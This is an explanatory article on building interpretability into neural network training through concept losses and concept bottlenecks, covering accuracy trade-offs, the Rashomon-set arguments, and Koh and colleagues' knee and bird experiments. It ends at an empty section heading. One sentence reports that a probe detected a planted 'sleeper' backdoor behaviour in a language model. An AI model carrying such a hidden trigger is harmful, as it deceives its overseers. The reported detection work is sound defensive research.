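# Interpretability constraints and flexibility in neural network training objectives

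## What does it mean to train a neural network to be interpretable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers show the network examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's answers are good. Nobody can tell how the trained network reaches an answer just by reading these numbers. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. Most of this research examines networks after training, but some of it changes the training itself so that the network contains internal quantities a person can name and check, such as "striped wing" in a network that identifies birds.

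Researchers first did this with image classifiers and short lists of hand-labelled properties. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training an 8-billion-parameter language model with more than 33,000 such properties. For both the small models and the large one, it is unclear whether the named quantities represent the properties they are named after, and how much a network loses by having them.

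### Activations, loss and concepts

In the bird network, a photograph enters as a long list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list holds one score per species, and the lists in between are the network's activations. Language models follow the same pattern, but with words as input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations of its model Claude as the numbers in the middle. These numbers have no labels. One of them might rise whenever a wing has stripes, or the information about stripes might be spread over 500 of them and mixed with information about the foliage behind the bird.

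Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is a single number computed from the network's answers to examples whose right answers people already know. The training procedure works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The task loss is the part of the loss that measures error on the task itself, such as naming the bird or predicting the next word. The bird network's task loss doesn't measure whether the network uses wings or stripes, so any internal structure that produces the right species name gives a low task loss, whether or not a person could follow it.

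A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, together with the internal variable meant to represent it. Madsen and colleagues similarly define it as something the model computes with, paired with a plain-language description of what it represents. The definition needs both parts because the variable may not represent what the description says, and much of the trouble in this field consists of such mismatches. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal account, in which a concept pairs a set of descriptions with exactly the set of objects that satisfy them. For example, "red" is paired with all the red things in a collection and nothing else. A network's value for the concept is then a probability, say 0.9, that the object in the picture belongs to that set.

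### A preference or a restriction

One way to get concepts into a network is to add something to the loss. People label the training photographs with their concepts (striped wing: yes, hooked beak: no), and a concept loss penalises the network when the variables reserved for those concepts get them wrong. The whole objective becomes

L = L_task + λ · L_interp

where L_interp is the auxiliary term, here the concept loss, and λ is a weight that sets how much it counts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give this as the standard form for models that learn from labelled concepts.

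The other way is to restrict the architecture, which determines which numbers each part of the network receives. In a concept bottleneck, the part that makes the final prediction receives only the predicted concept values, so training cannot produce a network that bypasses them.

A preference in the loss offers no such assurance. Suppose training could end at either of two solutions. Solution A has a task loss of 0.30 and a concept loss of 0.50, so it names birds well but spots stripes badly. Solution B has a task loss of 0.34 and a concept loss of 0.10. If λ is the weight on the concept loss, their totals are 0.30 + 0.50λ and 0.34 + 0.10λ. B has the lower total only when 0.40λ is larger than 0.04, which requires λ to exceed 0.1. At λ = 0.05 the totals are 0.325 for A and 0.345 for B, so training that minimises the total ends at A, the outcome the concept loss was there to prevent.

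An engineer can raise λ to lower the concept loss, but adjusting λ does not give full control over the trade-off. Suppose there is also a compromise, C, with a task loss of 0.33 and a concept loss of 0.30. An engineer who wants the best classifier with a concept loss of at most 0.30 should choose C. But no value of λ makes C minimize the total loss, because A has a lower total than C whenever λ is below 0.15, and B has a lower total than C whenever λ is above 0.05.

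Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to fixed penalties in general. Their proof uses a problem with one variable, which is to minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is arcsin(ε). If a penalty c · sin(x) replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1 and at 0 for every c above 1, so no choice of c gives the right answer. In practice, finding a usable λ also takes repeated training runs, because λ sets how the penalty trades off against the main objective, not the level the network reaches. In their example, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, and a search over values of λ took seven full runs to come within one percentage point of that target. They propose stating the required level and adjusting the penalty's weight automatically during training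 until the network meets it. They accept fixed penalties where the extra term expresses a mild preference, and much of the work on concepts is of that kind. Their objection matters more for a hospital that must be able to check a diagnosis finding by finding, because that is a strict requirement.

The architectural restriction guarantees that the prediction passes through a given concept variable, but not that the variable represents the intended concept, such as stripes. Bottleneck models that learn from labelled concepts therefore usually include a concept loss as well. Because the variable's meaning depends on this loss rather than on the architecture, training can still sacrifice some of that meaning, even though it can't change the path the prediction takes.

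The word "hard" has two senses in this literature. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017), the training procedure balances a soft constraint against the other terms of the loss but enforces a hard constraint. Ramirez and colleagues also use "hard" for requirements that must be met. In most papers on concept bottlenecks, however, a "hard" model passes on only 0 or 1 for each concept, while a "soft" model passes on a probability such as 0.83. Even a "soft" concept bottleneck is therefore a hard constraint in the older sense. "Binarised bottleneck" is a less ambiguous name for the kind that passes on only zeros and ones.

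### Why not explain the finished model?

This effort would be unnecessary if researchers could train a network on the task loss alone and find the concepts afterwards. Researchers usually look for concepts with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a finished network's activations. If the probe predicts "striped wing" accurately, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it to name the bird.

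Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information in a network that is of no use for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help with the task. Yet for one of these networks, a probe distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network of the same type trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

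Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When the researchers used random word representations instead, accuracy for the same type of network fell to between 63% and 64%. This was still above chance, and about the same whether or not the task required tense. They then built an artificial task in which only the first letter of a string mattered, and randomly inserted the letter c into half of the strings. A probe identified which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task.

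Those networks were small and of types that language models have since replaced, but recent work still accepts the lesson. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available and used information as well established. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe that a model uses a property.

Researchers can test after training whether a network uses the information a probe finds. They can delete the direction the probe reads from the activations and see whether the output gets worse, or copy that part of the activations from one input into the network's run on another and see whether the output shifts to match. Barez and colleagues caution that deletion can leave traces behind or damage neighbouring concepts, and that an unchanged output proves little, since the network may hold the same information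 in a second place. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such tests narrow the gap without closing it. They add that two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation of one may contradict an explanation of the other. Their remedy is to fix the concepts and their connection to the output before training starts. They have built a model on that conclusion, so they have a stake in it.

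There is still a good case for leaving training alone. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, so they don't reduce its accuracy, and they work on the models people already use. They are also getting better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model, one that turns an activation into a short text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training the pair to rebuild activations accurately makes the texts more informative, though on one of the five tests the gain was only from 83% to 86%.

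The researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts repeatedly mentioned Russian well before any appeared in the output. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A list of concepts written in advance would probably not have included this problem. The method also has serious weaknesses. The texts contain invented details at a rate that further training did not reduce, and when the researchers edited a text to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the result back into the model, the poem changed only about half the time.

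For some purposes, it is enough to detect that information about a concept is present in a model. Barez and colleagues report that a simple probe could detect when a deliberately planted "sleeper" behaviour was active in a language model, scoring a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such an alarm can work without anyone knowing how the model uses the information. The argument for training with concepts is strongest where a person wants to change a concept and predict how the model will respond.

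### When is a concept legible?

Barbiero and colleagues propose that a model is interpretable to a user when the two reach the same result from the same inputs, once the model's variables are translated into the user's terms. Interpretability therefore depends on the user and comes in degrees. A radiologist, for example, may be able to follow a model that others can't. It can't be checked exhaustively even for tiny images, because a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. A handful of concept values is far easier to check, which is a large part of the appeal of using concepts.

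A single internal variable is legible if a person can describe it correctly and its effect on the output matches that description. The easiest test is concept accuracy, in which researchers compare the predicted concept values with the true labels on examples the network has not seen. This test can show that a variable meant to represent stripes has little to do with them, but it cannot show that the final prediction ignores a variable that tracks stripes perfectly. Probes have the same weakness.

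An intervention tests whether the model uses a concept. A person changes the concept's value by hand and lets the model recompute its output. Changing "striped wing" from 0 to 1 should make the striped species more likely by about as much as the model's own account of the concept implies. Madsen and colleagues require that the predicted and observed changes in the output differ by no more than a stated tolerance. They also require that the edited value stay within the range that occurred in training, because outside that range the output may be little more than guesswork.

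A variable can pass both tests and still mislead if it carries information beyond what its label describes, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated effect of intervening on this variable is correct, but someone reading the label still has a false idea of what drove the output.

### What the concepts can cost

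Papers report lower accuracy more often than any other drawback of interpretability constraints. The fair baseline is the same network trained on the task loss alone. Barez and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks lose accuracy when the list of concepts omits features the task needs.

The amount of extra compute varies greatly with the method. The concept module of the model from Madsen and colleagues accounts for 4% of its parameters (the adjustable numbers). By contrast, Barez and colleagues report that training a language model with most of its weights forced to zero takes substantially more compute than ordinary training. This method makes the model's inner workings easier to trace without naming any concepts. Finding a good λ also requires repeated training runs, and papers that report only the final run omit the compute used for the others.

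Then somebody has to label the concepts. Sinha and Zhang think concept models scale poorly because people have to do this work, and newer projects hand much of it to language models. Madsen and colleagues had a machine annotator label over a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This saves people's time, but the concepts can only be as good as the annotator's labels.

A network restricted to named concepts also cannot use features that nobody named. This limitation can go undetected on the test set. If the listed concepts are enough to identify every bird species in the dataset, the restricted network can score as well as an unrestricted one. But if a new species differs from a familiar one only in the curve of its bill, and bill curvature is not on the list, the restricted network cannot tell the two apart.

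The list is also awkward to extend. Adding bill curvature after training means relabelling old photographs and retraining at least the part of the network that reads the concepts, whereas adding a probe leaves the network unchanged. Barez and colleagues consider this a particular drawback for safety work, where the most important failures may be ones nobody thought to name.

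## Must an interpretability constraint reduce accuracy?

If a network may use only named features, it seems bound to lose accuracy whenever an unnamed one would have helped. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a very general version of this argument. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort the available models into interpretable ones and the rest. Let H be the full set and H_I the interpretable part of it. Every member of H_I is also a member of H, so

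lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I.

If the best bird classifier of any kind has an error of 4%, the best interpretable one may have an error of 4% or 6%, but it cannot have an error of 3%.

This argument applies to a concept bottleneck as long as the baseline is the same network without the restriction, since the baseline could compute anything the bottleneck computes. A concept loss leaves the set of possible networks unchanged but can change which one has the lowest total loss. That network still can't have a lower task loss than the network that minimises task loss alone.

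The best model that satisfies an interpretability constraint can be as accurate as the best model without one. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. How much accuracy is lost then depends on the task and the constraint.

### The ceiling set by the concepts

For a concept bottleneck, the price has a part that anyone can calculate from the data. Suppose the final predictor sees the true value of every concept and nothing else. Two birds with the same concept values then look identical to it, so the best it can do is name the most common species for each combination of values. Its accuracy is at most

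Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c),

where c runs over the combinations of concept values, P(c) is the share of cases with that combination, and P(y | c) is the share of those cases whose right answer is y.

Suppose that in half of the photographs, the concepts fit only one species. In the other half they fit two species, which differ only in the curve of the bill, a feature the concept list omits. One of the two accounts for 70% of these photographs and the other for 30%. The best predictor using the concepts always guesses the more common of the two, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, or 85%. It gets every bird of the rarer species wrong, and more training can't recover those 15 points. Accuracy could reach 100% if the predictor used the full photographs, which show the bill, or if bill curvature were added to the list.

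The ceiling matters only relative to the accuracy the full input allows. If the photographs were so blurred that a model using the whole picture could reach only 72% accuracy on the ambiguous half, restricting it to the concepts would lower its accuracy there by one point instead of 15.

Barbiero and colleagues state that concepts C keep everything in the input X that matters for the answer Y when I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This condition is sufficient for equal accuracy but not necessary. Suppose the concepts put the chance of a sparrow at 70%, while the full photograph would put it at 60% for half of these birds and 80% for the rest. The best guess is "sparrow" either way, so accuracy stays the same even though the concepts have lost information. But a language model's task loss depends on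 the probabilities it assigns to possible next words as well as on its top guess, so lost information raises that loss even where the top guess doesn't change.

### Finite data and imperfect training

The nested-sets argument compares the best models in two sets, but training rarely finds the best model in either. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the additional error that comes from learning from a limited sample and fitting some of its noise. A constraint can raise approximation error but never lower it. It may lower estimation error, however, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit noise. The constrained model is more accurate when estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

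Suppose the best possible unconstrained model has an error of 4%, but training on the available data produces one with an error of 10%. The best constrained model has an error of 6%, and training produces one with 8%, so the constraint improves accuracy. The gap between the trained model and the best possible one, 6 points without the constraint and 2 with it, is the estimation error. In the standard bound that Dziugaite and colleagues quote, it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If both gaps shrink at that rate, four times as much data halves them and the two models tie at 7%. With a hundred times as much data, the unconstrained model has an error of 4.6% and the constrained one 6.2%. The same interpretability constraint can therefore raise accuracy in a small study and lower it in a large one.

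The theory doesn't supply such numbers for real neural networks. The bound depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the models in a set can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a set with a huge VC dimension may still behave like a small one on the data that occur in practice. They also note that the smaller set's advantage can disappear when the larger set contains a nearly perfect model and the smaller one does not. The larger set's estimation error may then shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, which is much faster than the usual 1/√n. This could matter a good deal for photographs of birds, where a nearly perfect classifier probably exists.

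Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that researchers decide which models count as interpretable without using the training examples. A concept list written in advance satisfies this assumption, but a list extracted from the training data may not, and they leave that case open. Concept labels also complicate the comparison, because they give the constrained model information about the training photographs that a network trained only on species names doesn't receive.

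Even with unlimited data, training may fail to find a good constrained model when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made up of three lists of conditions on yes-or-no properties. The answer is yes if every condition on at least one list holds. A person can read such a rule easily, but if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient procedure can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form from examples. The task becomes feasible if the learner may write the same rule as one long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w". With 20 properties there are up to 40³ = 64,000 such conditions, and the result may be very hard to read. Here, requiring the readable form adds no approximation error and reduces the number of examples needed, so its only disadvantage is the extra computation.

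### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. She argues that a short list of rules often performs about as well as a deep neural network on such data.

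One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A machine learning algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three if-then rules based on age, previous offences and sex, and the list's true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that a simple model can match the best complex one. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

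Her work on New York's electrical grid raises a different objection to the nested-sets argument, which assumes a fixed dataset. Algorithms for predicting failures differed by at most 1% on a given version of the data. Because her team could read the models, they were able to find errors in the data and build better features, which improved performance far more than the choice of algorithm did. For a network with a fixed list of concepts, the equivalent would be noticing a missing concept and adding it.

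Some comparisons on tabular data find that interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. The best transparent method trailed the best ensemble, which combines many decision trees, by less than 5% in accuracy on average. That loss is modest, but some users would care about it.

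### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin's explanation of why simple models do so well starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set as all models whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance θ of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to this set. They argue that a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model.

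A toy version of the argument by Semenova and colleagues starts with 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly optimal. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and these are a random selection, the chance that at least one is nearly optimal exceeds 99%. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the same chance requires about ten times as many simple models. They admit that the random selection is artificial, since simple models aren't chosen at random in practice.

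Their more realistic theorem replaces chance with two conditions. The loss must change smoothly, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. If both hold, the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of a certain size that fit inside it, because each ball contains one. The second condition matters more, because if the simple models are all in one small region of the space, the Rashomon set can be enormous and still contain none of them.

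Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 tabular datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees, and compared five common algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests. Where the ratio was large, all five performed within about 5% of one another. A ratio of around 10⁻³⁷ percent counted as large because there are so many possible trees. The algorithms sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small too, so similar performance does not prove that the ratio is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) still recommends running several different algorithms first as a rule of thumb, because if they perform alike, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

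Semenova and colleagues set the tolerance θ to 5 percentage points, so a model could count as nearly optimal while making five more errors per hundred cases than the best one. A developer comparing image classifiers would probably consider that a substantial loss of accuracy.

### From tables to images and text

Semenova and colleagues warn that their decision trees may not represent other models well on image data. Noise is a more basic limit. The same input can have different outcomes, as when two defendants with identical records behave differently after release. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models generalise worse and analysts choose a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as its best model.

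Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise, as when the label is whether a picture contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language processing in this category and says that extremely complex neural networks dominate there. Her argument therefore gives little reason to expect that image classifiers can be made interpretable without losing accuracy.

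However, her classification of language is questionable. Many words can follow "the bird landed on the", so predicting the next word is a noisy problem by her own definition. But noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce, and language models train on so much text that developers have much less reason to choose a simpler class of model.

Large networks have many equally good solutions. Madsen and colleagues describe their training method as a way of narrowing that set, so that different runs share the same concepts and the same rule for crediting them, despite different weights. But many weight settings can compute the same function, and Semenova and colleagues warn that such duplicates can inflate a Rashomon set. Duplicates could be useful for interpretability, since one version of a function may have legible variables where another does not. A constraint that only selects among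 such versions need not change any predictions. A bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts also removes functions that depend on the missing information. No theorem guarantees that a model limited to a few hundred hand-picked concepts can approximate every good bird classifier.

The best evidence on images in Rudin's earlier paper comes from prototype networks. These compare parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities to identify the species. They were about as accurate as the networks researchers built them from, though harder to train. Because training chooses the prototypes, they can capture a bill shape that a predefined list of concepts omits. The result is therefore evidence that constraining how an image classifier reaches its answer need not reduce accuracy much,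 but it is much weaker evidence about constraining which features the classifier may use. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision, but the method searches only among prototype networks, so finding many good ones doesn't show that they match the best unrestricted network.

### When the cost should be zero, small or large

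A bottleneck should reduce accuracy very little when the concepts determine the answer as well as the full input does and the network can recognise them reliably. Small recognition errors can add up. If naming a species takes ten concepts, and the network gets each right 98% of the time with independent mistakes, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time. With a complete list of concepts and few training examples, the constrained network may even be more accurate than an unconstrained one, but this advantage should shrink with more data. A concept loss without a bottleneck should also reduce accuracy very little if the network has spare capacity, because it can compute the concepts and still use other information in the input.

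The constraint should reduce accuracy only slightly when the list of concepts leaves few cases ambiguous. If 4% of the photographs have concept values shared equally by two species, a model that uses only those concepts can classify at most 98% of the photographs correctly. The loss should also be small when the full input hardly helps with the ambiguous cases, as in many medical and criminal records.

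The constraint should reduce accuracy substantially when the input nearly determines the answer, training data are plentiful and the concept list is short. Passing on only zeros and ones should reduce it further if the concept probabilities carried useful information. Language modelling through a short list should also lose much accuracy, even though the next word is uncertain, because so many details of a text affect which words are likely to come next. Adding concepts can never lower the best achievable accuracy, although it gives the network more to recognise. A side channel that bypasses the concepts should recover much of the lost accuracy.

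If a bottleneck scores clearly above the ceiling on a large test set, its final predictor must be receiving information beyond the true values of the concepts.

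## How does a concept bottleneck work, and what did it cost in the first experiments?

Most later work on bottlenecks starts from the experiments in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). In 2009, researchers had already built systems that recognised faces or animals by first predicting named attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues asked whether a modern network would also lose accuracy if it had to predict concepts first. Their method takes an existing image network, resizes one of its layers to hold one number per concept, and adds a loss that pulls each number towards its concept's label. People have to label the concepts only in the training data, because the network predicts them for new images.

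### Three ways to train the two halves

A concept bottleneck has two parts. The concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f turns that list into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example consists of an image x, its true concept values c and the right answer y. Below, L_Y is the task loss, L_C is the concept loss summed over the concepts, and Σ is a sum over the training examples.

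Independent training fits each part to the human labels without reference to the other:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

During training, f therefore receives a clean 1 for every striped wing. In use it receives the output of g, which might be 0.6.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to the predicted concepts instead of the true ones:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

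If g tends to give striped wings a value of only 0.6, f can learn to treat 0.6 as a sign of stripes.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)].

Here the task loss also shapes g, so training can move a concept value away from its label if that improves the final answer. Koh and colleagues note that the objective approaches that of an ordinary network as λ shrinks to zero, and that sequential training corresponds to an infinitely large λ.

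### The knee and bird experiments

The knee data consisted of 36,369 X-ray observations of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The network had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which ran from 0 to 3 in this experiment. Radiologists had assessed each X-ray for the ten concepts, which described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other concepts that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Including them made the predicted grades less accurate, because the network had too few examples to learn them from.

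The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 attributes in each photograph. Their labels were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to all its photographs, so if most crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them got it. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

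For both tasks, they started from standard image networks already trained on a large, general collection of photographs. For the knees, f was a small three-layer network. For the birds, it was a single linear layer, which scores each species by adding up weighted concept values.

The first experiments compared the bottlenecks with three other models. One had the same layers but no concept loss, and another had neither the concept loss nor the resized layer. The third, the multitask model, had a concept loss but no bottleneck.

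| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Unconstrained, same layers | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Unconstrained, without the resized layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
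| Multitask | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average distance from the right value that gives large mistakes extra weight. Grade errors are in steps on the severity scale. Concept errors are in standard deviations, so the bottlenecks' concept predictions were typically off by about half a standard deviation. The bird errors are the percentages of wrong answers.

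On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint versions were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network, and the independent version was about as accurate, given the variation between training runs. On the bird task, all three versions were less accurate than the unconstrained network with the same layers, by more than the variation between runs. The joint version made 2.4 more errors per hundred photographs, and the other two made between 6 and 7 more. Koh and colleagues call the independent and sequential bottlenecks "slightly worse" on this task, which understates the difference, because an increase in the error rate from 17.5% to 24.3% means 39% more mistakes.

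Training with the concept loss made the labelled concepts easier to read from the network than ordinary training did. The bottlenecks predicted them with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for linear probes on the unconstrained network. F1 is a stricter measure than error rate here because it ignores correct answers of "absent". Most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, which makes a low error rate easier to reach.

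### What the multitask model shows

The multitask model has a concept loss like the joint bottleneck's, but its final predictor can use everything in the last layer. Comparing the two is the most direct early test of how rewarding a model for learning concepts differs from forcing it to predict only from them.

The multitask model had the lowest error on the birds. The concept labels alone seem to have helped a little, reducing the error from 17.5% to 16.2%. The bottleneck therefore raised the error by 3.7 points compared with a model that also learned from concept labels, rather than the 2.4 points measured against the model without them.

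On the knee data, the multitask model's error of 0.425 was so close to the best bottlenecks' 0.418 that the gap could be due to chance. The multitask model also achieved about 70% of the bottlenecks' improvement over the unconstrained network, so most of that improvement probably came from the radiologists' additional labels, which any architecture could have used, rather than from the bottleneck.

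However, the multitask result is not evidence that the network's concepts were legible. The model computes the concepts on one branch and the species on another, so changing "striped wing" from 0 to 1 on the concept branch does not change the predicted species, even if the network used stripes to identify the bird. Koh and colleagues left the multitask model out of their later experiments for this reason, and their table of concept errors has no entry for it. Even a very low concept error, like an accurate probe, would not have shown that the network used the concepts to predict the species.

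### Correcting the concepts by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects the model's mistakes by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded true ones. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any change of training scheme had produced. Most of the concept values came from a single radiologist, whereas at least two had read each X-ray for the overall grade. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that finding out would take careful studies with people.

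The independent bottleneck did best once all ten concepts had their true values. This makes sense because its f had learned from true values, while the f of the other two had adapted to g's predictions. Before any corrections, it had the highest error of the three on the knee data, so an engineer choosing a training scheme needs to know whether anyone will correct the model's concept values when it is used.

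Two further knee experiments showed that accuracy figures do not predict how well a model responds to corrections. In the first, Koh and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. Its concept values matched the labels less closely, and correcting them slightly increased the error. In the second, they replaced the three-layer f with a linear one. Task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. A linear layer adds the same amount for a bone spur whatever else is wrong with the knee, which is probably too crude for this scale. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) go further in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, calling performance under intervention the only robust indicator of whether a concept bottleneck is interpretable.

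Corrections were harder to make on the birds. For each concept, g produces a logit, an unbounded score that a fixed formula converts into a probability. The sequential and joint versions of f took logits as input, and correcting a concept to a probability of exactly 1 would have required an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data if it was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, so they could use one answer about wing colour to correct "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour.

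These corrections substantially reduced the error of the independent and sequential bottlenecks, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. They did not help the joint bottleneck, the most accurate of the three. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was the reason and trained another joint model that passed on probabilities. It responded better to corrections, but its error before any corrections was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. A joint model that people could usefully correct therefore had an error about 5 percentage points higher than the unconstrained network, roughly twice the gap in the table.

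*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) raises a more basic objection to the percentile rule. The concept loss requires a logit to predict its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information, so no single value represents only "striped wing". Joint training encourages this leakage, although *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that it also occurs without it.

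Some of the bird corrections were wasted because Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the bird error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 if the expert started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 50%. The advantage was smaller when they corrected whole groups. The expert still had to answer seven questions about every photograph, one for each of 7 of the 28 groups, compared with 11 in random order.

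Newer models also benefit from corrections. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the values of all the concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 83.16%. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that the same number of increases went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 53.54%, so the improvement depended on raising the right ones. But the correctly labelled increases also made the model misclassify 9.92% of the birds it had previously classified correctly.

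Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and the "true" values come from the majority vote for the species. A real person would look at the bird in the photograph, which might be a drab female of a species whose values describe the colourful male.

### Changing the background

An unconstrained network may learn to identify a bird partly by its background. To test whether concepts protect against this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so every robin might appear against the sky. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains instead.

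The unconstrained network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottlenecks still depended somewhat on the background, since their concept errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs.

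They describe this as a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to give such protection. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports that caution. In its tests on waterbirds and landbirds, models with only bird-related concepts coped well when the backgrounds changed. Models with only background concepts largely kept their performance on the kinds of picture most common in training, but their scores on the hardest groups fell by 0.075 to 0.117 on a 0-to-1 scale. A bottleneck can learn a misleading association, as an ordinary network can, if its list includes the concepts involved.

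### Why the birds cost more than the knees

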